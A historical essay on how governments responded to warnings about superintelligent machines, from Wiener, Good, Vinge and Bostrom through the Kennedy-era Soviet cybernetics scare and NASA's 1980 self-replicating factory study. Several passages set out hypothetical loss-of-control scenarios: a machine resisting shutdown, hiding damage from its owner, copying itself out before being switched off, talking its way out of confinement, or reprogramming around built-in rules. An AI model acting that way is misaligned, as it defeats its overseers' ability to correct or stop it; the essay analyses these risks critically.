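# How Governments Responded to the Prospect of Superintelligent Machines, 1961 to 2026

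## What the warning said and what a government can do about it

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. The word usually refers to something nobody has yet built. Scientists have warned since the mid-twentieth century that people might build such a machine and then fail to control it. Since 1961 governments have responded with intelligence reports, advisory studies, clauses in laws, summits, bills and, in 2026, talks between the United States and China.

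The people who raised the warning disagreed about how and how soon the danger would arise, and whether any law could prevent it, so the officials who took it up were sometimes responding to different claims.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave an early version of the warning in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quoted his remark that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing said people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments. Most later writers return to that off switch and ask whether anyone could use it.

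### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, which he presented in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, he argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, so people can always step in and change its course. The journal *Science* published a revised version in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

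Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of game program gives fixed weights to a few quantities its programmer chose, such as the pieces gained and their freedom to move, and plays whichever move scores highest. A learning program adjusts the weights itself. From time to time it stops, goes back over the record of past games, works out which weights would have matched the wins best, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat the person who had programmed them.

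Wiener saw two dangers in this. One was that a machine may finish acting before people understand what it is doing, even if they could understand it given time. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch is in the same position if he does not know when to press it.

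The other danger was a badly stated goal. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped months earlier. Wiener also expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Armies would have to train these machines on war games, because nobody could train them on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could secure "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

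Wiener thought the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, but that a machine well short of superintelligence could still be dangerous. He asked scientists to think harder about where their techniques might lead, but did not propose a law or an agency.

The first careful argument about a machine beyond all human ability came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, developed it from talks that, as flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* records from his own note, he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. The argument is short:

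1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones in turn.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

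Good's first step, that a machine could surpass people at everything, already implies that it could surpass them at designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, which Good did not prove. If design problems get harder faster than the designers' ability grows, progress slows down.

Good wrongly thought that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, and he was in favour of building it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on "the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, so an official who read it in 1965 could have taken it as a reason to hurry. His condition that the machine be docile is also easy to lose. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends his sentence about the last invention before that condition.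 Good had taken control seriously, writing in 1959 that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented the argument at a symposium in Ohio in March 1993, co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. His paper opens the invited talks in the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). NASA's co-sponsorship does not mean that the agency endorsed the argument. A volunteer group of the centre's engineers ran the event to air speculative ideas, and the same volume contains a proposal to colonise the galaxy.

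Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future fail, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought a computer or a large network might become superhumanly intelligent, or people might reach that level through close links with computers or through biology.

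Most earlier writers had not discussed governments. Vinge did, but argued that they could not help. He wrote that even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that banning them only ensures that "someone else will get them first".

He was as pessimistic about keeping the machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One day for the masters would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find helpful advice that happened to set him free. He also thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the versions without them.

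Vinge also described how the gap in Good's argument could make his own prediction wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, but a minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than most assumed. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten billion times too weak to match the brain. Engineers would then fail to automate increasingly complex design work, improvements in computers would level off, and the runaway would never start.

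Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, gave a reason to expect the machine to resist correction, which earlier versions of the warning lacked. Bostrom (2012) defended two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily a kinder one. The second is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims. A machine with the goal of making bottles and one with the goal of proving theorems will both fail if someone switches them off, and both will do better with more money and more computers. Such a machine therefore has a reason to keep its owner from noticing any damage it does, whereas in Wiener's factory the damage stops when the owner notices.

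In *Superintelligence*, which brought these ideas to a wide public, Bostrom (2014) considered this alongside Good's explosion and asked whether people could arrange the starting conditions so as to survive it. He argued that their one advantage is that they move first. He concluded that safety research should be done early, since it might take longer than building the machine. Critics pointed to the limits of the AI of the time, which are a reason to doubt that the machine is near but not to doubt that preparing for it takes a long time. The book soon had influential readers. Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, $1.5 million of it towards a centre under Bostrom, and Khatchadourian (2015) profiled Bostrom at length for *The New Yorker* in *The Doomsday Invention*.

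### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of three leading AI laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of Meta signed. But by late 2026, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was writing that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

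The sentence does not explain how extinction would come about or mention superintelligence. The organisers kept it short on purpose. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. A headline in the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. That suspicion is fair for the executives who signed, but much less so for the professors of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The lasting effect on governments was that officials could no longer treat the warning as the concern of philosophers and novelists, because the people building the systems had signed it.

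### Three fears

Officials who speak of the danger of advanced AI may mean any of three things, and often more than one at once.

One fear is that a rival state, Vinge's "someone else", will get the machine first. People can hold this fear without believing in an intelligence explosion or a machine rebellion, as long as they believe the machine confers power. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, for example because it has copied itself to outside computers before its operators could switch it off. The third is that machines will take people's work. In his popular 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener expected "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for factory labour doing purely repetitive tasks, and Vinge expected automation to move into higher and higher jobs.

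The three fears call for different policies. Fear of a rival is a reason to go faster and keep secrets, while fear of losing control is a reason to slow down and let outsiders look. The fear about work is a matter for taxes, training and social insurance, and it would remain even if every machine obeyed perfectly and every rival fell behind. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the first two fears in Washington, where the White House wants to win an AI race with China, and politicians and industry leaders fear that a superintelligence could get out of control and end humanity.

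The fears can also reinforce each other. If a government hands a launch decision to a machine because its enemy's machine is faster, its response to the first fear makes the second come true. Wiener's war-game example is very close to this.

### What a government can do

Short of doing nothing, a government that takes the warning seriously has roughly six courses open to it.

- It can study the matter, by commissioning a report or asking its intelligence agencies. This costs little and commits nobody.
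- It can fund research, either to build more capable machines or to make them safe. A single budget may do both.
- It can require reports, so that developers must tell officials what they are building. Such a duty needs a trigger, and the usual one is a compute threshold, a legal limit set by the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations. Regulators can count calculations before anyone knows what the model can do, but the count is only a rough guide to that.
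- It can impose licensing, which means that a developer must have permission before building or releasing a system, much as an American power company must have a licence before it runs a nuclear reactor.
- It can ban the thing outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed this for superintelligence, with penalties that Tom's Hardware compared to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.
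- It can negotiate with other governments. This is the only course that meets Vinge's objection directly, because it binds the "someone else" too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that the world had already cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

A government can also ask companies to cooperate. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release; earlier drafts had said 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order's opening section attributes this voluntary approach to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,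 2026). Governments can make such requests quickly, but companies can legally decline them.

Any rule stronger than a request has to define what it covers, and the terms are unsettled. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A program that only plays chess is narrow AI, however well it plays. A single system that could draft a contract, find the fault in a bridge design and run a payroll as well as the people who do those jobs would be close to AGI. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI, and Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* presents the three in that order, as successive stages.

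American official usage has differed from this since September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported that the order gives SI the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a spam filter. Documents from before the order may keep the old term, and Giella found agencies using both terms on the same web page. She also noted that the industry usually writes superintelligence as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words. When Sanders asks Congress to ban superintelligence, he therefore means the machine that Good and Bostrom described, whereas the White House competition inviting children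 to explore Super Intelligence is about the AI they already use.

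## The Kennedy administration and Soviet cybernetics, 1961 to 1964

In October 1962 members of the Kennedy administration began to worry that self-teaching machines might win the Cold War for the Soviet Union. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party had named cybernetics, Wiener's science of control and communication, among the sciences that would build communism, though the Soviet press had called it a fraud ten years earlier.

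### From pseudo-science to the Party Program

The Soviet campaign against cybernetics began with a magazine cover. In January 1950 *Time* pictured an early American computer, the Harvard Mark III, with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in Nautilus that Boris Agapov, the science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, responded that May by mocking the capitalists' dream of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots. Agapov had not read Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, but the book disappeared from Soviet libraries after his attack. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii then wrote two more attacks, taking most of his arguments from Agapov. Wiener had written, as a criticism of capitalism, that computers would devalue the human brain. Iaroshevskii wrote that people who thought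 this way concluded that much of humanity must be exterminated.

The critics called cybernetics both a pseudo-science and a dangerous weapon, and the Soviet military wanted it as a weapon. In the month of the *Time* cover, two state agencies began competing in secret to build large computers for military calculations. Seven copies of the winning machine, the Strela, went into service, and scientists used it to help design the hydrogen bomb. Researchers on such projects avoided even the phrase "logical operations" because it might have implied that a machine could think.

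After Stalin died in March 1953, scientists who had earned credit through weapons work began to push back. In August 1955 the journal *Problems of Philosophy*, which had printed some of the attacks on cybernetics, published a defence of it by three leading figures in military computing. They argued that cybernetics worked and so must be ideologically correct, without trying to reconcile it with Marxist philosophy. Scholars then used its name to bring back subjects that Stalin had suppressed, such as genetics, which became "biological cybernetics". In the decade after his death, bureaucrats joined scientists and philosophers in supporting cybernetics (*Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*).

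Soviet cyberneticians' boldest plans were for the economy. They regarded economic planning as one giant feedback system, according to Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). Regional computer centres would collect and process economic data and pass the results to planners, whose decisions would change the economy and so produce new data. Linking all the centres would create "a single automated system of control" for the country. In October 1961 the cyberneticians published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, just in time for the Party's Twenty-Second Congress. The congress adopted a Party Program that promised wide use of cybernetics and computers in industry, planning, accounting and management.

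The Soviet party programme was a statement of aims. Many officials saw that computers might take decisions out of their hands, and they delayed the reform with reviews and reorganisations until it stopped. American analysts who read the enthusiasts' books and speeches mistook them for a description of government policy.

### Ford's briefing and Schlesinger's memo

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. Its analysts feared that automated factories would raise Soviet productivity so much that cheap exports could disrupt world markets. In August 1961, two months before the Party congress, senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to society as a whole. They predicted that automated teaching would bring up a "New Communist Man" and that the resulting model society would demoralise the West.

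John J. Ford, who headed the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics, spoke informally to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on 15 October 1962 at the home of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. He told them that the Soviet Union was building communism on "a fundamentally cybernetic strategy", and that this was a serious threat to the United States. According to Gerovitch, he kept his audience's attention until news arrived that the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba.

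Officials asked Ford for more even during the missile crisis. On 17 October he sent a summary of his unfinished talk to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian serving as President Kennedy's special assistant. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He argued that the Communist countries had a joint programme to decide the East–West conflict through cybernetics, while the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy. Continuing to ignore this, he wrote, would be "unwitting compliance" with the enemy's main strategy.

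Three days later Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He warned that by 1970 it might have whole groups of industries "managed by closed-loop, feedback control employing self-teaching computers". He added that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

In closed-loop control, a computer measures what a plant is doing, compares it with the target and adjusts the machinery without an operator. A thermostat does the same for room temperature. A self-teaching computer would also change its own rules based on the results, as the checkers program that Wiener described changed its weights. Schlesinger was therefore predicting that within eight years learning machines might run whole branches of Soviet industry, though no country had anything like that in 1962.

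Ford and Schlesinger thought Soviet computers were dangerous because they assumed the machines would do what Soviet leaders wanted. The possibility that a machine might escape its owner's control played no part in the officials' alarm. Later warnings were more dramatic but still assumed that people would control the machines. In 1967 Colonel Raymond Sleeper, who commanded the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, wrote that Americans might have a "cybernated" system imposed on them from a command centre in Moscow.

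The episode still counts as an early security reaction to machine intelligence. Schlesinger's warning depended on the machines' ability to learn and to manage, since faster arithmetic alone would not have given anyone control of an industry. The government also responded much as it would have to a new weapon. The CIA assigned analysts, cabinet members heard a private briefing, and the president asked for a comparison of the two sides.

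### The Wiesner panel

Schlesinger took the subject to the president in November, once the missile crisis had eased. On 28 November, Kennedy dictated a memo asking his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel on cybernetics that would compare American and Soviet work and consider "what this means for the future". Wiesner had run the electrical engineering department at MIT and regarded Norbert Wiener as his mentor. He chose the biophysicist Walter Rosenblith as chairman. The members included the psychologist George Miller, the mathematician John Tukey, the computer scientist Willis Ware and the economist Kenneth Arrow.

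Arrow did not consider the threat serious. He wrote that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than what American corporations, taken together, were already doing in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations. The Soviets were collecting enormous amounts of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to make good use of them. He doubted that computers could give any economy perfect stability. He thought that better information would do more for economic policy than computers, which might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

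These remarks come from a letter that Arrow wrote to Walter Heller, Kennedy's chief economic adviser, on 1 November 1962, four weeks before Kennedy asked for a panel. Gerovitch presents them as part of the panel's sober evaluation, but the letter is weak evidence of what the panel decided, although it is good evidence of what a leading economist thought. A copy is among Schlesinger's papers, so he had an expert's rebuttal at some point, perhaps before he spoke to the president.

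In February 1963 Wiesner received a manuscript by George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré, who predicted that a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap" would soon worry the West as the missile gap had. The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that had featured in the 1960 election and turned out not to exist. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", but he sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's further research and the publication of a revised version of the manuscript.

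Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and another future Nobel laureate, also took part in the panel's work. In his 1991 memoir, which Baltic Worlds quotes, he recalled a thick CIA report to Kennedy about a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics. The panel, he wrote, had reported that it was "a fairy story". Simon was writing nearly thirty years later, however, and Gerovitch, who cites 1963 reports from the files of Wiesner's office, describes a study that ended early when Kennedy was killed in November and Wiesner resigned soon afterwards.

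In 1964 Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

### What the CIA reported and what existed

Despite the panel's doubts, the CIA sent a secret report to about a hundred people in the Pentagon, the State Department, NASA and other agencies in February 1964. The report mentioned plans for a "Unified Information Net". Ford took his case to the public in November with a paper at Georgetown University. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, also published an introduction for officials and the military, *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (Levien and Maron, 1964).

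Gerovitch compared the agency's claims with what the Soviet Union had. Much of his evidence concerns the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the Soviet government created in Moscow in 1963 to design the computerised system for managing the economy.

| CIA report | Claim | What Gerovitch found |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects were drawing up plans for the system's Moscow centre, on a site already selected | The institute had a few crowded rooms and no computers. Builders finished its new premises only in the mid-1970s |
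| 1965 | Regional groups of computer centres would be connected by 1967 | The institute received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, and installed it in a local high school |
| 1966 | 350 computer centres "might become nodes" in the government's "nervous system" | Centres rarely had more than one computer and had no links to a network. All Lithuania had nine computers in 1968 |

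The institute's first "network" was two computers. Its staff connected the Ural to a better machine in Leningrad because the Ural was too weak to run their experiments alone.

The figure of 350 centres was plausible, since a country of more than 200 million people could have that many, with a machine or so each, alongside nine computers in one small republic. The claim that these centres would become nodes was weaker, because organisations that had a computer guarded it and did not want to share it with outsiders. The analysts were more careful about this than the phrase "nervous system" suggests. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported that the Soviets were still at an early stage with the network. It counted 240 centres in December 1964 and 350 a year later, and explained in a footnote that the extra 110 were centres "built or identified"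 during the year. Some of the growth may therefore have come from analysts finding centres that already existed.

They were less careful with other signs of growth. They reported that six new cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled the total in a single year, but their own descriptions show that the institutes at Yerevan and Baku were existing computer centres that had been reorganised.

The same report contains evidence against Schlesinger's forecast. In September 1965 Soviet engineers held a national conference on automatic control in Odessa and aboard a steamship on the Black Sea. Americans who attended thought that most Soviet work on computer control was still at the planning stage or used the computer only to process and display data for human operators, and had not reached closed-loop control. The largest known Soviet computer, the BESM-6, could do up to a million operations a second,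 but its input and output equipment only matched what Americans had had for six years. The conclusions at the front of the report nevertheless describe a marked acceleration.

The overestimate arose partly because the analysts relied heavily on published Soviet literature, and the people who wrote about cybernetics were mostly its advocates. Their books, journals and conferences were a better measure of their ambition than of how many working machines they had. The analysts did notice the gap between research and industry, but they blamed Soviet weakness in computing on poor production technology and thought the scientific knowledge was sound.

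The Soviet armed forces had more money and were building their own network. In the mid-1960s the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to let civilians share it. Officials replied that the ministry got as much money as it asked for and the economists got nothing, and that if the two cooperated "neither of us will get any money". The institute soon gave up the information system and turned to mathematical models.

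In the 1970s the Soviet government introduced computers into economic management on a large scale, but every ministry built a separate system that could not work with the others. As a result, Gerovitch writes in Nautilus, the number of documents circulating through the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

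### Whether a machine could surpass man

The CIA also studied Soviet artificial intelligence under that name. In *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, the CIA (1964) described a field that analysed how people reach particular kinds of decision, wrote the steps down as procedures and tried to build machines to carry them out. The analysts thought such machines would help the Soviet state when an official had to decide without all the facts, or had all the facts but far too many for any person to handle. They called the field "far out" and its potential impossible to evaluate. They judged that Soviet research, after a late start, was about level with American work and likely to advance at least as fast, and they thought important theoretical results were highly probable within five years.

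They also reported a debate much closer to the question of superintelligence. In June 1962 about 1,000 specialists met in Moscow to discuss the philosophical problems of cybernetics. One question was whether a machine could surpass people in intellectual work, including creative tasks such as formulating new problems. P. K. Anokhin, a leading neurophysiologist, thought not, because a machine only solves problems that people set, using procedures that people give it. Wiener had attacked that belief two and a half years earlier. V. M. Glushkov, who led the cybernetics institute in Kiev, and A. A. Feldbaum, an electronics specialist, replied that existing machines could already pose and solve other problems on their own while working on a complicated one.

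Glushkov still set a limit. He said a machine might become "smarter" than one man, or even a group, but never smarter than human society as a whole, because people had created machines for their own use and would always matter more in thought and knowledge. This is a weak argument about ability, because a machine's purpose does not determine how capable it can become. Good was about to argue the opposite of Glushkov's view. He gave the first of his talks on the ultraintelligent machine in October 1962, the month of Ford's briefing, though there is no evidence that Good knew of the briefing or Ford of the talk.

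The analysts described the Moscow debate as a sign of unusual intellectual freedom in the Soviet Union. Their three conclusions concern official support, open discussion and the rate of progress, and none deals with how people would control a machine that surpassed them.

### Whether the scare paid for American AI

In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began to spend heavily on artificial intelligence, including on Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. Marvin Minsky, one of MIT's leading AI researchers, remembered it as "heaven". His group had more money than it could spend, so when two projects competed it could do both.

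Gerovitch connects this money with the alarm over Soviet cybernetics, based on the timing and the people involved. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran ARPA's computing office, had attended Wiener's weekly discussions after the war. He was close to Wiesner and had worked closely with Rosenblith and Miller, who later sat on the cybernetics panel. While at ARPA he also worked for Wiesner's office, which annoyed some of his Pentagon superiors. Gerovitch concludes that the scare drew American science administrators' attention to the relation between people and machines, but also made the word "cybernetics" politically suspect. Money could then go to similar ideas under other names, while cybernetics itself struggled. Heinz von Foerster, one of its leading figures, recalled that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could".

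Simon wrote in his memoir, however, that American research in artificial intelligence would have had all the funding it could use for years if the panel had called the Soviet project dangerous. By his account, the scientists on the panel resisted that temptation, though they stood to gain from a scare. ARPA funded the research anyway, which suggests that it had other reasons for doing so.

Licklider published his plan for networks of "thinking centers", which people would share and work with directly, in 1960, before the Party Program and Ford's briefing. When he made his case to Pentagon officials, he argued that military command and control needed computers that responded to people at once. He does not appear to have needed a Soviet threat to civilian industry to make that argument.

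It is plausible but unproven that the scare over Soviet cybernetics helped to fund American AI. Licklider could easily have heard about the panel through these friendships, but they are not evidence that it changed what he spent. Gerovitch cites no budget paper or memo in which anyone at ARPA gives Soviet cybernetics as a reason for a grant.

ARPA's spending led to a computer network of the kind the Soviet planners had wanted for themselves. In 1963 Licklider asked the research groups he funded to standardise their systems so that their computers could exchange data. Robert Taylor, who ran the same ARPA office from 1965 to 1969, took the practical steps that produced the ARPANET, which grew into the Internet. The ARPANET was at first meant only to let research groups share computers, and Gerovitch thinks it may have succeeded because its goal was so modest.

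### A thinking machine for the NSA, and a commission on jobs

Elsewhere in the American government, the prospect of a thinking machine caused no alarm. Howard Campaigne was chief of research at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping service, from 1957 to 1970 (NSA's *Growing Up with Computers*). He urged in the agency's journal that someone build such a machine, in a piece that NSA's list of released articles, *Declassification Initiatives*, dates to winter 1965. In the passages that Ptak, a dealer in science books, has reproduced, Campaigne calls building the machine "a matter of self-respect", like climbing Everest or putting a man on the moon. He laughed at the forecast that a machine would soon be chess champion, because nobody lets bicycles into an Olympic footrace. He added that if the rules of chess ever had to forbid mechanical help, researchers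 would be getting close to one of their goals.

His six-page bibliography includes I. J. Good's May 1963 paper on the "economical construction" of an ultra-intelligent machine. The NSA's head of research therefore knew of Good's idea, at least by title, around the time Good published his best-known version of it. The bibliography does not show whether he shared Good's concern about keeping such a machine docile.

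Congress was concerned about automation's effect on work, and in 1964 it created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. The commission's 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that machines were eliminating particular jobs without reducing the total amount of work to be done, and blamed high unemployment mainly on slow growth in demand. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a minimum income for every family. Congress had taken up one part of Wiener's warning, which he had been making since 1948, that automation would leave many people with no work worth paying for.

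## NASA's 1980 study of machines that might not be switched off

In the summer of 1980, four members of a NASA-sponsored study designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself, and asked whether people would always be able to switch such a machine off. They wanted the United States to build these machines but thought the machines themselves might become humanity's adversaries, whereas Ford and Schlesinger had feared intelligent machines in Soviet hands.

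### Why NASA wanted a factory that copies itself

NASA estimated that keeping one person in orbit cost about $2 million a year. Astronauts could work outside the craft for only an hour or two a day, so each of those hours cost around $10,000, against $10 to $100 for a worker on the ground. NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979) argued that spacecraft far from Earth also had to look after themselves, because instructions that took hours to arrive could come too late to prevent a disaster. It was the summary report of a group that the astronomer Carl Sagan chaired and that included Marvin Minsky. The group judged NASA to be five to fifteen years behind the leading edge in computing, according to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

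Carrying finished machinery into space was the other great expense. At a workshop in June 1979, a group of NASA advisers considered machinery that would make copies of itself from local materials. Their example was making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon for satellites that would generate 500 gigawatts. A 100-ton factory that only made cells would need 6,000 years, but if it first made copies of itself, the job would take less than 20. If, for illustration, each factory took a year to build another, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years, and together they could do the 6,000 years' work in about six.

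In a speech in San Francisco in September 1979, Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, said that the technology for a self-replicating machine already existed and that engineers could develop one in a decade or so. Five months later the magazine *Omni* reported that the speech had embarrassed some NASA officials, who said privately that the agency had no detailed plan for self-replicating robots.

### The team and its factory

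The plan came out of a ten-week summer study that NASA ran with the American Society for Engineering Education at the University of Santa Clara in California. Eighteen university teachers worked with fifteen NASA engineers, and the study cost less than $1 million. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited the proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which NASA published.

Freitas and Merkle write that the study's leaders had quietly decided to avoid fully self-replicating machines as too controversial, until Frosch arrived in the third week and insisted that somebody look at them. Four participants then formed their own team. Robert Freitas was one of the four, so this is an insider's account, but it fits Frosch's recollection that he could never push the subject as much as he wanted. Richard Laing, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, led the team. The other two, Rodger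 Cliff and Georg von Tiesenhausen, worked at NASA centres, and von Tiesenhausen had helped develop the German V-2 rocket.

A self-replicating factory can build another factory like itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the logic about thirty years earlier. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with a tape of instructions. Following the tape, the machine picks up parts, discards the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a copy of its body. Then it copies the tape, gives the copy to the new machine and starts it.

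The team's lunar factory would begin as a 100-ton "seed" and, with no supply of ready-made parts, would have to turn lunar soil into materials, materials into parts and parts into machines. The main engineering problem was closure, the factory's ability to supply every material, part and technique needed to build it. A factory that made everything except its computer chips would still depend on deliveries from Earth.

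As a first step the team proposed a demonstration on Earth. One robot would assemble a second from ready-made modules, plug in its power cord, copy its own software onto a diskette, put the diskette into the new robot and press the start button. The team estimated that this would take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million.

### Why nobody could guarantee good behaviour

In section 5.5.2 of the proceedings, on the implications for human evolution, the team warned that artificial intelligences might become adversaries whether or not they reproduced, and that replicating machines might become a threat whether or not they were intelligent. The team considered the question practical because both technologies seemed likely within a few decades.

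The study began with the idea that people want an intelligent machine to do what is good for them, even when they forget to say what that is. If someone tells a literal-minded idiot to drive a bulldozer into the parking lot, he will do so even if the lot is full of cars. Wiener's bottle factory illustrates the same problem.

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had offered an answer in his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless an order conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The team called the laws "an excellent prescription of what is required but not of how to accomplish it". They said the laws would hold only if a robot did not injure people and also had common sense, intelligence and consciousness. They argued that a robot with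 all four properties would protect people as well as it could, and that if it ever hurt someone, it would see its error at once and never repeat that kind of mistake.

This is the weakest argument in the section. A robot could use common sense, intelligence and consciousness for good or ill. Any protection comes from the rule against injury, and the engineers' problem was how to build that rule in. People with plenty of common sense hurt others on purpose, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to count on intelligence either. Learning from mistakes also helps little if the robot's first mistake is a disaster. The team's list also leaves out Asimov's clause about inaction, which is the part that would require a robot to look after people.

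The team had better grounds for saying that nobody knew how to put such qualities into a machine, and cited Good's 1965 paper for this. The qualities might emerge by themselves as computers grew more complex, which would make their arrival a "totally uncontrolled experiment". The team cited James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* for that phrase. If consciousness came before the other three properties, they wrote, the outcome could be catastrophic, so researchers must make sure it came last.

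The advice to get the safe properties first resembles Bostrom's later argument for starting safety research early. But the team oddly counted intelligence among the safeguards and treated consciousness as the danger, whereas Good and Bostrom worried about very intelligent machines, which can do harm whether or not they are conscious.

The team then supposed that engineers did find rules worth building in, and considered where they might put them. Each place had a flaw.

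- The engineers could write the rules into the machine's program. But a machine that has to survive and reproduce in unpredictable surroundings must be able to reprogram itself to some extent, so it may program around them.
- They could fix the rules in hardware that software cannot change. Clever software can get round such hardware in a complex system, and a machine that repairs itself can also rewire itself.
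- They could spread the rules through so much of the machine that it could not understand them all at once. The team thought that this might not help either.
- They could leave the rules out of the machine's stored description of itself. Laing had shown in the 1970s that a machine could begin with almost no knowledge of its own structure, inspect itself completely and build a copy from what it found.

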